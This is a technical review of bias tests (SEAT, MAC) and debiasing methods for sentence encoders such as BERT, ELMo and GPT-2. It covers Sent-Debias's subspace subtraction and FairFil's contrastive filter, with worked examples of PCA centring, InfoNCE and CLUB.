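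May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect bias but cannot show that an encoder has none. When they fed in single words instead of sentences, neither GPT nor BERT showed a significant association even between flowers and pleasantness (0.20 and 0.22), an association both had presumably learned. They also warned against using the average effect size as an absolute measure of bias, but many later papers use it to rank debiasing methods.

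### Two averages for the same BERT

Liang and colleagues' average of 0.354 for BERT is one of these figures. *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) reports 0.620 for the same six tests and the same model, uncased BERT-base. Both figures are averages of the scores' absolute values.

| Test | Liang and colleagues | Meade and colleagues |
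|---|---|---|
| Career, names | 0.477 | 0.931 |
| Career, group terms | 0.108 | 0.090 |
| Mathematics, group terms | 0.253 | −0.124 |
| Mathematics, names | 0.254 | 0.937 |
| Science, group terms | 0.399 | 0.783 |
| Science, names | 0.636 | 0.858 |
| Average size | 0.354 | 0.620 |

The most likely cause is the choice of sentence vector. Liang and colleagues used the software library's "pooled output", the CLS vector after one more trained layer. Meade and colleagues describe averaging the final vectors of all tokens when they applied their debiasing methods. They do not state which vector they used to score the untreated BERT, but a fair comparison would require the same one. Reimers and Gurevych had found that averaged token vectors match human ratings of similarity much better than CLS vectors do, so averages would plausibly also show associations more clearly. Small differences in the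 templates could also contribute. Scoring both vectors with the same code would settle whether the choice of vector is the cause.

The career test with names shows how much such choices matter. May and colleagues found a nonsignificant effect size of 0.08 with the CLS vector of a case-sensitive BERT-large. The two papers on BERT-base found 0.477 and 0.931, and the latter was significant. Someone who read only one of these papers could conclude that BERT associates men with careers barely or strongly, depending on the paper.

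Meade and colleagues also applied SEAT to race and religion. BERT's average effect size was 0.620 on seven race tests, the same as for gender, and 0.492 on four religion tests. Christian terms were significantly closer to pleasant words than Muslim terms were (effect size 1.009), but they did not differ significantly from Jewish terms.

GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, was the only baseline model in their survey with no significant gender effect. It averaged 0.113 on the six gender tests. This is weak evidence that GPT-2 has little gender bias. Another test, StereoSet, compares the probabilities a model assigns to two ways of completing a sentence. GPT-2 gave the stereotyped one the higher probability in 62.65% of the gender examples, slightly more often than BERT (60.28%). Meade and colleagues argue that SEAT's failure to detect gender bias in GPT-2 casts doubt on the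 test. SEAT can detect some associations in GPT-2, because it found significant racial associations in the model's vectors.

Results from further training also cast doubt on SEAT's reliability. Meade and colleagues trained GPT-2 further using two methods meant to reduce bias, but its average gender effect rose with both. It rose from 0.113 to 0.480 when they used Wikipedia text balanced by swapping gendered words, and to 0.476 when they left the text unswapped and increased dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Because the results are so similar, the extra training itself may have changed the vectors in a way that let SEAT detect existing associations.

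### Random seeds and design choices

In *How Reliable are Model Diagnostics?*, Aribandi, Tay and Metzler (2021) trained five BERT-base and five BERT-large models. Within each size, the models differed only in the random seed, which determines the initial parameters and the order of the training text. On some SEATs, models of the same size had scores with opposite signs, and the significance of the results varied from seed to seed. Even for a single model, the result often changed when they replaced the CLS vector with the vectors of the target or attribute words. Yet the models performed nearly equally well on ordinary tasks. For example, the base models averaged 91.2% at classifying film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points.

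Aribandi and colleagues also used k-means clustering to check whether sentences for different concepts, such as pleasant and unpleasant things, form separate groups, and found that they often do not. SEAT compares averages over these groups, which mean little if the encoder does not cluster each group's sentences together. The researchers point out that BERT is trained to predict words, with no direct constraint on the angles between sentence vectors.

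But some of the variation between seeds could be real. If two training runs produce models with different biases, a good test should give them different scores. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) measured gender bias in BERT models trained from different seeds, using a task that involves working out whom a pronoun refers to. The average scores per seed were 0.45 ± 0.11, whereas the spread would have been about 0.05 if the seed had made no difference to the bias. *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (2022) found that bias scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between training runs. Neither result involves SEAT, so both suggest that models trained in the same way do differ in bias. A score therefore describes one trained model and not BERT in general, though this doesn't make SEAT reliable. Seeds cannot explain the gap between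 0.354 and 0.620, because both papers used the same published parameters.

*Mind Your Bias* varied the design of the test on ELMo, BERT, GPT-2 and two language models from 2022, OPT and BLOOM. Whole-sentence vectors gave smaller and less often significant effects than the vectors of the words of interest. Reddit comments produced significant results more often than templates did, but the templates tended to give larger effects. First names worked better than group terms for measuring racial bias. For gender, the two worked about equally well, and group terms bring in fewer unwanted associations because a name also hints at age and ethnicity. With sentence vectors, only the association of flowers with pleasantness was significant in all five models. Fixing the coding errors reduced the disagreements between published results.

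Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su (2024), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings*, also call SEAT ineffective for BERT, partly because four of the six gender tests were not significant on a debiased version. That argument is weak, since successful debiasing would have the same result. They also observed that scores became erratic when they added context to the templates, which agrees with what May and colleagues found.

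### When a sentence contradicts the stereotype

Each of SEAT's templates contains only one word of interest, so the test reveals little about how an encoder combines a group word with a profession. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, studied this combination in Dutch, with sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). They trained a BERT model from scratch on 508 Dutch books, about 26 million words. They also trained a linear classifier to separate the vectors of male words, such as "vader" (father), from those of female words, such as "moeder" (mother), and used its weights as the gender direction. By the end of BERT's training, the classifier was more than 92% accurate on words it had not been trained on.

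Next they generated 5,148 sentences, took the vector of the profession word in each, and projected it onto the gender direction. They counted a sentence as correct if the profession fell on the same side as the person in the sentence. By this measure, 82.5% of the sentences that matched the stereotype were correct, compared with 43.7% of those that contradicted it. Dutch has female forms for some professions, such as "directrice" for a female director, and these usually fell on the female side (83% even when they contradicted the stereotype). But when a woman had a typically male profession and the sentence used the ordinary form of the word, only 9% were correct.

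One can rearrange these figures to isolate the effect of the subject. For professions in their ordinary form, the share of vectors on the male side was:

| Profession | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly male workforce | 93% | 91% |
| Mostly female workforce | 40% | 40% |

Changing "man" to "woman" therefore made almost no difference to which side the profession fell on. Grammar explains part of the pattern, because the ordinary Dutch profession names were historically masculine and are now used for everyone. But it cannot explain all of it, because most typically female professions fell on the female side in their ordinary form, even when the sentence was about a man.

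The subject may still have had some effect. Counting how many projections fall on each side of zero misses any shift that does not cross zero, and zero may not be the exact boundary, because the projection formula that Klein and colleagues give omits the classifier's constant term. They also studied only word vectors, not sentence vectors, from one training run of a model trained on far less text than the original BERT. A model trained on more text might make better use of the subject.

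If sentence embeddings behave similarly, debiasing with counterfactual pairs has a problem. The two sentences in such a pair differ only in words like "he" and "she", so comparing their embeddings shows how the encoder represents those words. The comparison would show little about the gender association of "plumber", because that association is nearly the same in both sentences and largely cancels out when one embedding is subtracted from the other.

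## Sent-Debias: subtracting a bias subspace from sentence embeddings (2020)

Sent-Debias, which Liang and colleagues published in July 2020, applies the subtraction step of Hard-Debias to sentence embeddings, using directions estimated from counterfactual pairs. The gender association of a word like "plumber" largely cancels within such a pair, so the subtraction removes it only to the extent that it lies in the same direction as the difference between "she" and "he".

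### The four steps

The first step is to list words that mark each group. For gender, Liang and colleagues took the ten word pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used for word vectors. For religion, they made six triplets of Jewish, Christian and Muslim terms, such as "synagogue, church, mosque" and "rabbi, priest, imam".

The second step puts these words into sentences. The researchers searched five collections of English text for sentences that contained a listed word, then made a copy for each of the other groups by replacing the word with that group's equivalent.

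| Source | Kind of text | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 (first 10%) | Wikipedia articles | 24.0 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Written film reviews | 19.2 |
| POM | Spoken video reviews by 1,000 people | 16.0 |
| Reddit | Online discussions of politics, electronics and relationships | 13.6 |
| MELD | Dialogue from the TV series *Friends* | 8.1 |

For example, a line from *Friends* about "the kind of strength that I want in the man I love" gets a copy in which "woman" replaces "man". Some copies may be ungrammatical, because the list pairs "her" with "his" and has no entry for "him". A mechanical swap would turn "I saw her" into "I saw his".

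In the third step, the encoder turns every sentence into an embedding. The researchers subtract a mean from each embedding, apply principal component analysis (PCA) and keep the k directions of greatest variation. These directions, v₁ to v_k, have length 1, are at right angles to each other and span the bias subspace.

The last step takes the embedding h of any new sentence and subtracts its projection onto each direction:

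h_new = h − (h · v₁) v₁ − … − (h · v_k) v_k

The result has a dot product of 0 with every direction in the subspace. Liang and colleagues do not report the k they used. Their appendix refers to "the gender direction" in the singular, so it may have been 1. *VERB* (2021), which compares ways of finding such directions in word vectors, says researchers rarely use more than one. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) is an exception. It applies the same subtraction to the outputs of selected attention heads (the units that make up self-attention) in a language model, using four directions per head.

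### Which mean to subtract

Subtracting the wrong mean can make the third step find the wrong direction. Suppose an encoder produces two numbers per sentence, the first for gender and the second for topic, and the data contains two counterfactual pairs, one about cooking and one about football. One can subtract from each embedding either the mean of its pair or the mean of its group (all the "he" sentences or all the "she" sentences).

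| Sentence | Embedding | Minus the pair's mean | Minus the group's mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He", cooking | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, −2) |
| "She", cooking | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −2) |
| "He", football | (3, 5) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| "She", football | (1, 5) | (−1, 0) | (0, 2) |

The means of the two pairs are (2, 1) and (2, 5). Subtracting each pair's mean from its embeddings leaves vectors that vary only along the first axis, so PCA identifies that axis as the gender direction. Removing it from the original embeddings leaves (0, 1) for both cooking sentences and (0, 5) for both football sentences, as intended.

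The group means are (3, 3) for "he" and (1, 3) for "she". Subtracting each group's mean from its embeddings removes the average difference between the groups, which is what PCA is supposed to find. Only the topic still varies, so PCA finds the topic direction. Removing that direction from the original embeddings leaves (3, 0) for both "he" sentences and (1, 0) for both "she" sentences, so the embeddings still encode gender but no longer distinguish the topics.

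Liang and colleagues' equation for this step uses the group means, but their summary of the algorithm uses a mean with the index i, which numbers the pairs elsewhere in the summary. The equation is probably an error, because Sent-Debias extends the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who use the same index for the mean of each pair. Implementing the equation as printed would probably remove the wrong information.

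The description of Hard-Debias has a similar pitfall. In one passage, Bolukbasi and colleagues describe applying PCA to the differences within pairs. Standard PCA first subtracts the mean of its inputs. Both differences in the example are (2, 0), so this would leave only zeros. The source code of Responsibly, a Python library that reimplements Hard-Debias, includes a comment that this passage is a mistake. The library instead subtracts each pair's mean from both vectors in the pair and applies PCA to the results. The two resulting vectors point in opposite directions and average to zero, so PCA's centring leaves them unchanged.

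Skipping the special centring doesn't work either. Ordinary PCA on the four embeddings finds a variance of 4 along the topic axis and 1 along the gender axis, so it picks the topic axis. *VERB* describes a simpler alternative, which is to take the difference between the two group averages. Here that is (3, 3) − (1, 3) = (2, 0), which lies along the gender axis, but the method gives only one direction.

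### Natural sentences and simple templates

Liang and colleagues hypothesised that a single bias subspace applies to all sentences, from "The boy is coding" to "The girls at the playground", and that estimating it accurately requires varied sentences rather than just simple templates such as "This is …", the kind SEAT uses.

Debiasing with simple templates lowered BERT's average on the six gender SEATs from 0.354 to 0.298, and debiasing with natural sentences lowered it to 0.256. The natural sentences did better even though SEAT consists of simple templates, which should have favoured the template method. But the set of natural sentences was probably much larger too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of naturalness. The 0.042 difference is also reported without error bars.

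Two further experiments varied the number of templates and the number of sources separately. Both used copies of BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 (is a film review positive or negative?), CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) and QNLI (does a sentence contain the answer to a question?).

In the first experiment, Liang and colleagues divided 13,750 templates from WikiText-2 into five equal parts and estimated a subspace from every combination of parts. More templates gave lower average effect sizes, although for the QNLI model the improvement soon levelled off. In the second experiment, they held the number of templates at 1,080 and drew them from one to four sources. More sources also gave lower effect sizes.

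They also report that the results became more stable as they added templates, but the design partly guarantees this. Any two combinations of four of the five parts share three, and only one combination uses all five, so the spread there must be zero. The falling averages are better evidence for using many varied templates.

Some later researchers used less varied text. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy retested the method using sentences only from English Wikipedia. *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space* (2025) used 2.5% of the Wikipedia text in each language to debias the last-layer vectors of multilingual language models.

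### Effects on the bias scores

The table shows the gender scores before and after Sent-Debias. Positive scores match the stereotype, and scores in bold moved further from zero. The last row shows the average absolute score.

| Test | BERT | BERT after SST-2 | BERT after CoLA | BERT after QNLI | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career, names | 0.477 → −0.096 | **0.036 → −0.109** | **−0.009 → 0.149** | −0.261 → −0.054 | −0.380 → −0.298 |
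| Career, group terms | **0.108 → −0.437** | **0.010 → −0.057** | 0.199 → 0.186 | −0.155 → −0.004 | −0.345 → −0.327 |
| Mathematics, group terms | 0.253 → 0.194 | **−0.219 → −0.221** | **0.268 → 0.311** | −0.584 → −0.083 | **−0.479 → −0.487** |
| Mathematics, names | 0.254 → 0.194 | 1.153 → −0.755 | **0.150 → 0.308** | **−0.581 → −0.629** | 0.016 → −0.013 |
| Science, group terms | 0.399 → −0.075 | 0.103 → 0.081 | 0.425 → −0.163 | **−0.087 → 0.716** | **−0.296 → −0.327** |
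| Science, names | 0.636 → 0.540 | −0.222 → −0.047 | **0.032 → −0.192** | −0.521 → −0.443 | 0.554 → 0.548 |
| Average size | 0.354 → 0.256 | 0.291 → 0.212 | **0.181 → 0.218** | 0.365 → 0.322 | 0.345 → 0.333 |

Of the 30 scores, 18 moved closer to zero and 12 moved further away. Pretrained BERT did best, with five of six scores improving. On the version fine-tuned on CoLA, four of six got worse. ELMo's scores hardly changed.

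Eleven scores changed sign. The largest change was from 1.153 to −0.755, in the mathematics test with names after fine-tuning on SST-2. This counts as an improvement because −0.755 is closer to zero, but the encoder now associated mathematics with women's names instead of men's. After fine-tuning on QNLI, the score on a science test went from a negligible −0.087 to a large, stereotyped 0.716.

One possible reason is that two opposite associations can cancel out, giving a score near zero. If a stereotyped association lies along the removed direction and an opposite one lies in the remaining dimensions, removing the first leaves the second. The effect size also doesn't depend on scale. Four sentences with association scores of 0.10, 0.06, −0.02 and 0.02 have the same effect size as four with scores a tenth as large. If debiasing shrinks all the associations proportionally, SEAT can therefore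 fail to detect the improvement.

Fine-tuning on CoLA alone lowered BERT's average bias score from 0.354 to 0.181, a larger reduction than Sent-Debias achieved on the pretrained model. But fine-tuning on SST-2 raised the mathematics score for names from 0.254 to 1.153. Liang and colleagues reasonably conclude that fine-tuning is not a reliable way to remove bias, although the mathematics test figures in their discussion don't match their table.

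When Meade and colleagues retested the method on BERT, the average absolute score fell from 0.620 to 0.434. Each of the six signed scores dropped by between 0.37 and 0.58. This roughly halved the four large stereotyped associations (the career test with names, for example, went from 0.931 to 0.350), but pushed the two scores that had been near zero to −0.298 and −0.626. All six scores also fell for the pretrained BERT in the table above. A method that lowers every score will look better on an encoder whose scores start out high.

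INLP, another projection method from 2020, had a lower average of 0.204 in the same comparison. On GPT-2, which showed no significant gender bias on SEAT before debiasing, Sent-Debias raised the average from 0.113 to 0.251.

For religion, Liang and colleagues measured bias with mean average cosine similarity (MAC), which Manzini and colleagues introduced in 2019 to handle more than two groups. MAC averages the distances between group terms and stereotype terms, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 1 counts as unbiased. Sent-Debias moved all three reported scores towards 1: from 0.035 to 0.379 for pretrained BERT, from 1.200 to 1.000 after fine-tuning on SST-2, and from 0.243 to 0.757 after fine-tuning on CoLA.

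These results are hard to interpret as a reduction in religious bias. MAC averages over the groups, which hides the differences between them. If the distances for three religions were 0.5, 1 and 1.5, MAC would be a perfect 1. Untreated BERT's score of 0.035 mainly means that its sentence vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Removing a large shared component would raise the score, even if that component had nothing to do with religion.

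Meade and colleagues measured religious bias with SEAT, which does compare groups, and found a much smaller effect. BERT's average fell from 0.492 to 0.439, while GPT-2's rose from 0.376 to 0.547. On the race tests, BERT's average barely changed, from 0.620 to 0.612. The ten gender pairs are mostly everyday words with close counterparts. Equivalent words may be harder to find for races and religions, since a "priest" and an "imam" differ in more than their religion.

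### The cost to other tasks

Removing a direction can also remove information that a task needs. Liang and colleagues compared task performance with and without debiasing (higher is better):

| Encoder | SST-2 | CoLA | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 92.7 | 57.6 | 91.3 |
| BERT, debiased | 89.1 | 55.4 | 90.6 |
| ELMo | 89.6 | 39.1 | – |
| ELMo, debiased | 90.0 | 37.1 | – |

"Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations" describes the losses in accuracy after debiasing as small, but the share of SST-2 reviews that BERT misclassified rose from 7.3% to 10.9%, an increase of about half. The paper suggests that some loss is to be expected on sentiment datasets because their labels correlate with gender. A classifier that has exploited this correlation should lose accuracy when it can no longer do so. If so, part of the loss is a sign that the method works, but the experiment can't show how much.

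The drop in CoLA performance is easier to explain as a loss of useful information. Judging that "Mary hurt himself" is ungrammatical requires knowing the genders of "Mary" and "himself", and Liang and colleagues suspect that debiasing can make such mismatches harder to detect.

These figures may not apply to a frozen encoder. The paper describes training a linear classifier on debiased embeddings, but the commands in Liang, Li and colleagues' released code, *sent debias*, also fine-tune BERT with the debiasing step switched on. The encoder can then adapt to the subtraction, for instance by storing useful information in other directions. A customer who receives only the embeddings can't fine-tune the encoder, so debiasing could reduce performance more.

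### One subspace for every sentence

Sent-Debias subtracts the same few directions from every sentence embedding, which assumes that bias lies in a linear subspace. *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) calls this a critical and unstated assumption of Hard-Debias. The researchers tested it on word vectors with a non-linear version of the method and found that a linear subspace did capture gender bias well. This somewhat supports subtracting directions, but those word vectors stay the same in every context. A sentence encoder could represent gender differently in a sentence about football than in one about a wedding.

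The experiment on template sources provides only indirect evidence on whether one subspace fits all sentences. Liang and colleagues take the benefit of additional sources as support for their approach, because a subspace estimated from varied text should generalise better. But if one subspace fitted all sentences equally well, 1,080 templates from a single source should give about the same result as 1,080 from four. The improvement could mean that gender directions differ somewhat between kinds of text and the estimated subspace is a compromise among them. It could also mean that a single source contains too few of the listed words. Measuring the angles between subspaces estimated separately from each source would help to decide between these explanations.

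The method cannot recognise which sentences are neutral, so it removes gender even from "she gave birth to me". *Bias Score*, which proposes a way to estimate gender bias in single sentences, also notes this limit. For a program that screens job applications, removing the applicant's gender may be the aim, but a search engine that uses the same embeddings could become worse at distinguishing "clinics for women" from "clinics for men".

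Sent-Debias is also limited because each subspace applies to only one version of one encoder. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so Liang and colleagues had to estimate a new subspace for each fine-tuned BERT. They left open whether a debiasing method could still work, unchanged, after fine-tuning. Estimating a subspace takes little compute, since it only requires encoding the template sentences and running PCA, without training the encoder further. This may be one reason the method has stayed in use. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) includes it in a Python package of fairness tools for language models.

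## FairFil: how a contrastive filter is trained on a frozen encoder (2021)

Sent-Debias subtracts the same few directions from every embedding. FairFil (Cheng et al., ICLR 2021) replaces the subtraction with a small neural network, the fair filter, trained on counterfactual pairs. Training aims to maximize the information shared by the filter's outputs for the two sentences in a pair, and to minimize the information each output contains about its sentence's sensitive attribute words.

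### Sentence pairs and a one-layer filter

Cheng and colleagues divide a sensitive topic, such as gender, into "bias directions", which are groups of people rather than directions in the embedding space. Gender has two, male and female, and their example for religion has four: Christianity, Islam, Judaism and Buddhism. Each sensitive attribute word belongs to one group, and they assume it has a "replaceable word" in each of the other groups, with the same meaning apart from the group. For example, the replaceable word for "boy" in the female group is "girl".

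The method creates a counterfactual copy x′ of a sentence x by picking another group and swapping in that group's replaceable words. For the gender experiments, Cheng and colleagues reused the ten word pairs and five text collections that Liang and colleagues used for Sent-Debias, which gave them 183,060 sentences.

The frozen encoder E turns both sentences into embeddings, and the filter f turns these into debiased embeddings:

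d = f(E(x)), d′ = f(E(x′))

The filter is a single fully connected layer with a ReLU function, which sets negative numbers to zero:

f(z) = max(0, Wz + b)

Each number in the filter's output is a weighted sum of all the numbers in the embedding z, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. Training adjusts only the weights W and the constants b. Cheng and colleagues do not state how long the output is. If it has 768 numbers, like BERT-base's embeddings, the filter has 768 × 768 + 768 = 590,592 parameters, about half a percent of the encoder's 110 million.

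Such a layer can remove a bias direction, as subtraction does. In the earlier example, a "he" sentence has the embedding (7, 1) and its "she" copy has (1, −7), so they differ along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A filter with the weights (0.8, −0.6) and no constant outputs 0.8 × 7 − 0.6 × 1 = 5 for the first sentence and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5 for the second. Because the layer sets negative sums to zero, an output can also respond to some embeddings and ignore others, which subtraction can't do. Cheng and colleagues criticise Sent-Debias for assuming that bias is linear, but a single ReLU layer is only mildly non-linear. The two methods differ more in how they choose their numbers. Sent-Debias runs PCA once, whereas FairFil adjusts its weights step by step to improve two estimates of mutual information.

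### Mutual information and its two bounds

Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable tells about another:

I(x; y) = average of log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if the variables were independent. In that case, the ratio is always 1 and its logarithm is 0.

Suppose half of a set of sentences contain "he", the other half contain "she", and each sentence has a copy with the pronoun swapped. "He" in the original is paired with "she" in the copy in half of all cases, compared with a quarter if the two pronouns were independent. The ratio is 2, so the mutual information between the pronouns is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). This equals one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Swapping the pronoun doesn't reduce the mutual information,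 because each pronoun still determines the other.

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for BERT embeddings, because their probability distribution is unknown and only samples are available. Researchers therefore use estimates that are meant to stay either below or above the true value. If training raises a lower bound to 4, the true value is at least 4, but if training reduces that bound to 0, the true value could still be large. For this reason, FairFil raises a lower bound (InfoNCE) on the information that d and d′ share, and reduces an upper bound (CLUB) on the information that d contains about the sensitive attribute word. Cheng and colleagues mistakenly write in one place that they minimise the lower bound, but their loss function maximises it.

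### InfoNCE: finding the right partner

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced InfoNCE in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018). It is the standard objective for contrastive learning, which trains a model to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones. In a batch of N sentence pairs, each d has one true partner, the d′ of its own counterfactual copy, and N − 1 wrong ones, the copies of the other sentences. A score function g takes two embeddings and outputs a number that should be high for true partners. InfoNCE is

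I_NCE = average over i of log [exp(g(dᵢ, dᵢ′)) / ((1/N) Σⱼ exp(g(dᵢ, dⱼ′)))]

This works like a multiple-choice test. The softmax turns the scores into a probability for each of the N candidates, and I_NCE is ln N plus the average log probability assigned to the correct candidate.

Suppose a batch has two sentences, and g gives each true pair a score of 2 and each mismatched pair a score of 0. The exponentials are 7.39 and 1, which average 4.19. The ratio of the true pair's exponential to this average is 7.39/4.19 = 1.76, and its logarithm, 0.57, is the estimate. If g gave every pair the same score, the ratio would be 1 and the estimate 0. Raising the true pairs' score to 5 would raise the estimate to 0.686. The estimate cannot exceed ln 2, or 0.693, because at best the scores identify the right one of two candidates with certainty.

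The InfoNCE estimate cannot exceed ln N, where N is the number of candidates. This ceiling is 4.85 nats for the batches of 128 pairs that Cheng and colleagues used. In *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025) proved that InfoNCE can fall short of the true value even when that value is no higher than the ceiling. If the true value for a single fixed comparison is 2 bits, InfoNCE with four candidates cannot exceed 1.19 bits, even though its ceiling is also 2 bits. With 64 candidates it can reach 1.93 bits. They argue against treating InfoNCE as an estimate of mutual information at all.

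FairFil uses the InfoNCE lower bound on mutual information only as an objective to maximize, so the bound can be loose. It must still be valid, which requires the pairs in a batch to be drawn independently. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) showed in a simulation that InfoNCE can exceed the true mutual information when they are not. A batch of sentences from one Wikipedia article might violate this condition, but a well-shuffled mixture of the five text collections should roughly satisfy it.

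### CLUB: failing to guess the word

The upper bound comes from *CLUB* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers. At the time, most methods for estimating mutual information gave lower bounds, which are of no use for reducing it.

In FairFil, CLUB relies on a network that tries to predict w, the embedding of a sensitive attribute word in the sentence, from the filter's output d. The vector w comes from BERT's table of token embeddings, so "he" has the same w in every sentence. The network outputs a mean and a variance for each number in w, which define a bell-shaped (Gaussian) probability distribution q(w | d). CLUB then compares the log-probability of the right word with the average log-probability of the words from all the sentences in the batch:

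I_CLUB = average over i of [log q(wᵢ | dᵢ) − (1/N) Σⱼ log q(wⱼ | dᵢ)]

Suppose a word embedding is a single number, +1 for "he" and −1 for "she", and the batch contains one sentence with each. The network predicts +0.8 for the "he" sentence and −0.8 for the "she" sentence, both with a variance of 1. The log-probability of a word is then −½ times its squared distance from the prediction, plus a constant that cancels out. For the "he" sentence, the right word gets −½ × 0.2² = −0.02 and the wrong one −½ × 1.8² = −1.62. Their average is −0.82, so the sentence contributes −0.02 + 0.82 = 0.8. The "she" sentence contributes the same, so I_CLUB, the average of the two contributions, is 0.8. If d contained no information about the word, the best prediction would be 0 for both sentences. Both words would then get −0.5, so I_CLUB would be 0.

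CLUB is an upper bound if q is the true distribution of w given d. CLUB minus the mutual information then equals log p(w) minus the mean of log p(w | d) over unrelated embeddings d, averaged over all words. Since p(w) is the mean of p(w | d), and the logarithm of a mean is never smaller than the mean of the logarithms, this difference cannot be negative. It is zero only if w and d are independent. The example agrees with this, since 0.8 nats is more than 0.69, the most information two equally common words can carry.

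In practice q is a trained network, and in *CLUB*, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the learned estimate may fall below the true value. They prove that it remains an upper bound as long as q describes the real pairs of d and w better than it describes randomly matched ones, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. When this condition fails, the estimate's error is smaller than the error in q, which is a useful limit only if q is accurate. Suppose d identifies the word with certainty, so the true value is 0.69, but the network has only learned to predict +0.5 and −0.5. The estimate is then 0.5, which is too low. A network that always predicts 0 gives an estimate of 0, although the filter has removed nothing.

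### The loss and the training loop

FairFil combines the two terms into one loss, which training minimises:

L = −I_NCE + β I_CLUB

The number β sets the weight of the CLUB term, which Cheng and colleagues call the debiasing regulariser. Their Algorithm 1 processes each batch as follows:

1. Find the sensitive attribute words in the sentences and look up their embeddings w.
2. Swap the words to create the counterfactual copies.
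3. Encode the sentences and their copies with the frozen encoder, and pass the results through the filter to get d and d′.
4. Compute I_NCE with the score function g.
5. Update q so that it gives the right words a higher probability, based on the current d.
6. Compute I_CLUB with the updated q.
7. Update the filter f and the score function g by gradient descent on L.

Cheng and colleagues also tested a version without the regulariser, which skips steps 5 and 6 and uses only −I_NCE as its loss.

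Steps 5 and 7 work against each other, much as in the adversarial method that Kenna applied to word vectors. Training makes q better at predicting the sensitive attribute word from d, and the filter better at preventing this. The filter can also change faster than q adapts. If it shifts the embeddings so that the current q predicts −0.8 for "he" and +0.8 for "she", the estimate in the example drops to −0.8, although true mutual information is never negative. Even when the current q can't predict the word from an embedding, a newly trained classifier may be able to.

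The score function g is a two-layer fully connected network with a single output, and two more two-layer networks produce the mean and variance for q. Cheng and colleagues trained for 10 epochs (passes through the data) with a learning rate of 0.00001, which is about 14,300 updates with 183,060 sentences in batches of 128. They give no value for β in their description of the settings, so anyone reproducing the results has to tune it.

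It also doesn't specify how g combines its two inputs, but the single output suggests that g takes both embeddings together. Poole, Ozair and colleagues compare the computation required by such designs in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019). A joint network has to process every combination in the batch, here 128² = 16,384 of them. If separate networks transform d and d′ and a dot product compares the results, 256 passes are enough. This computation is needed only during training. Afterwards the user discards g and q and keeps the filter, which adds one matrix multiplication per sentence.

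### Why the contrastive term need not remove gender

Cheng and colleagues explain their loss with a drawing of two overlapping circles, representing the information in d and d′. The overlap is the meaning the two sentences share, and the parts outside it are bias. Raising the mutual information enlarges the overlap, and in a perfectly debiased pair the circles coincide. This picture seems plausible, because "he" occurs in only one of the two sentences and "she" only in the other.

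This argument has a problem, which follows from the definitions but which no experiment described here has tested. With two groups and a one-to-one word list, applying the swap twice restores the original sentence. So if d shows that a sentence is about a man, it also shows that the copy is about a woman. Gender therefore belongs in the overlap of the circles, where it contributes up to ln 2, as in the pronoun example. Removing it can't increase the information a pair shares, and will usually reduce it.

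A filter that changes nothing would already maximize the mutual information, because no filter can add information about the other sentence. Tschannen and colleagues point out that smooth and invertible transformations also leave mutual information unchanged. FairFil's single layer can be such a transformation, since if the constants b are large enough, none of the sums is negative and the ReLU has no effect.

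The same conclusion follows from two definitions in *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2020), a study of contrastive learning on images. An encoder is sufficient if its output for one version of an image keeps all the information that this version contains about the other. It is minimal sufficient if it keeps nothing else. This is a useful goal for two random crops of a photograph. The position of one crop cannot be predicted from the position of the other, so a minimal sufficient encoder drops position and keeps the object that both crops show. With a reversible word swap, however, the whole copy can be worked out from the original, so a sufficient filter has to keep everything that distinguishes one sentence from another, including gender when it cannot be inferred from the rest of the sentence.

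InfoNCE can be higher for a filter that keeps gender than for one that removes it. For example, a batch might contain four sentences, about a man cooking, a woman cooking, a man playing football and a woman playing football. If the filter keeps only the topic, the two copies about cooking look the same, and g can do no better than give each a probability of one half. I_NCE is then ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69. If the filter also keeps gender, g can learn to give high scores to pairs with the same topic and opposite genders. It then identifies the right partner every time, and I_NCE approaches its maximum of ln 4 = 1.39.

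The effect weakens with more groups but does not disappear. If a text mentions four religions equally often and the swap picks one of the other three at random, knowing the original religion rules out one of the four candidates for the copy, which gives ln(4/3) = 0.29 nats of information. A larger dictionary also makes the swap less reversible, though the copy still reveals the gender of the original. For example, "his" and "him" both become "her", and *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (2024) lists only he–she, himself–herself and Mr–Ms as pairs that work in both directions.

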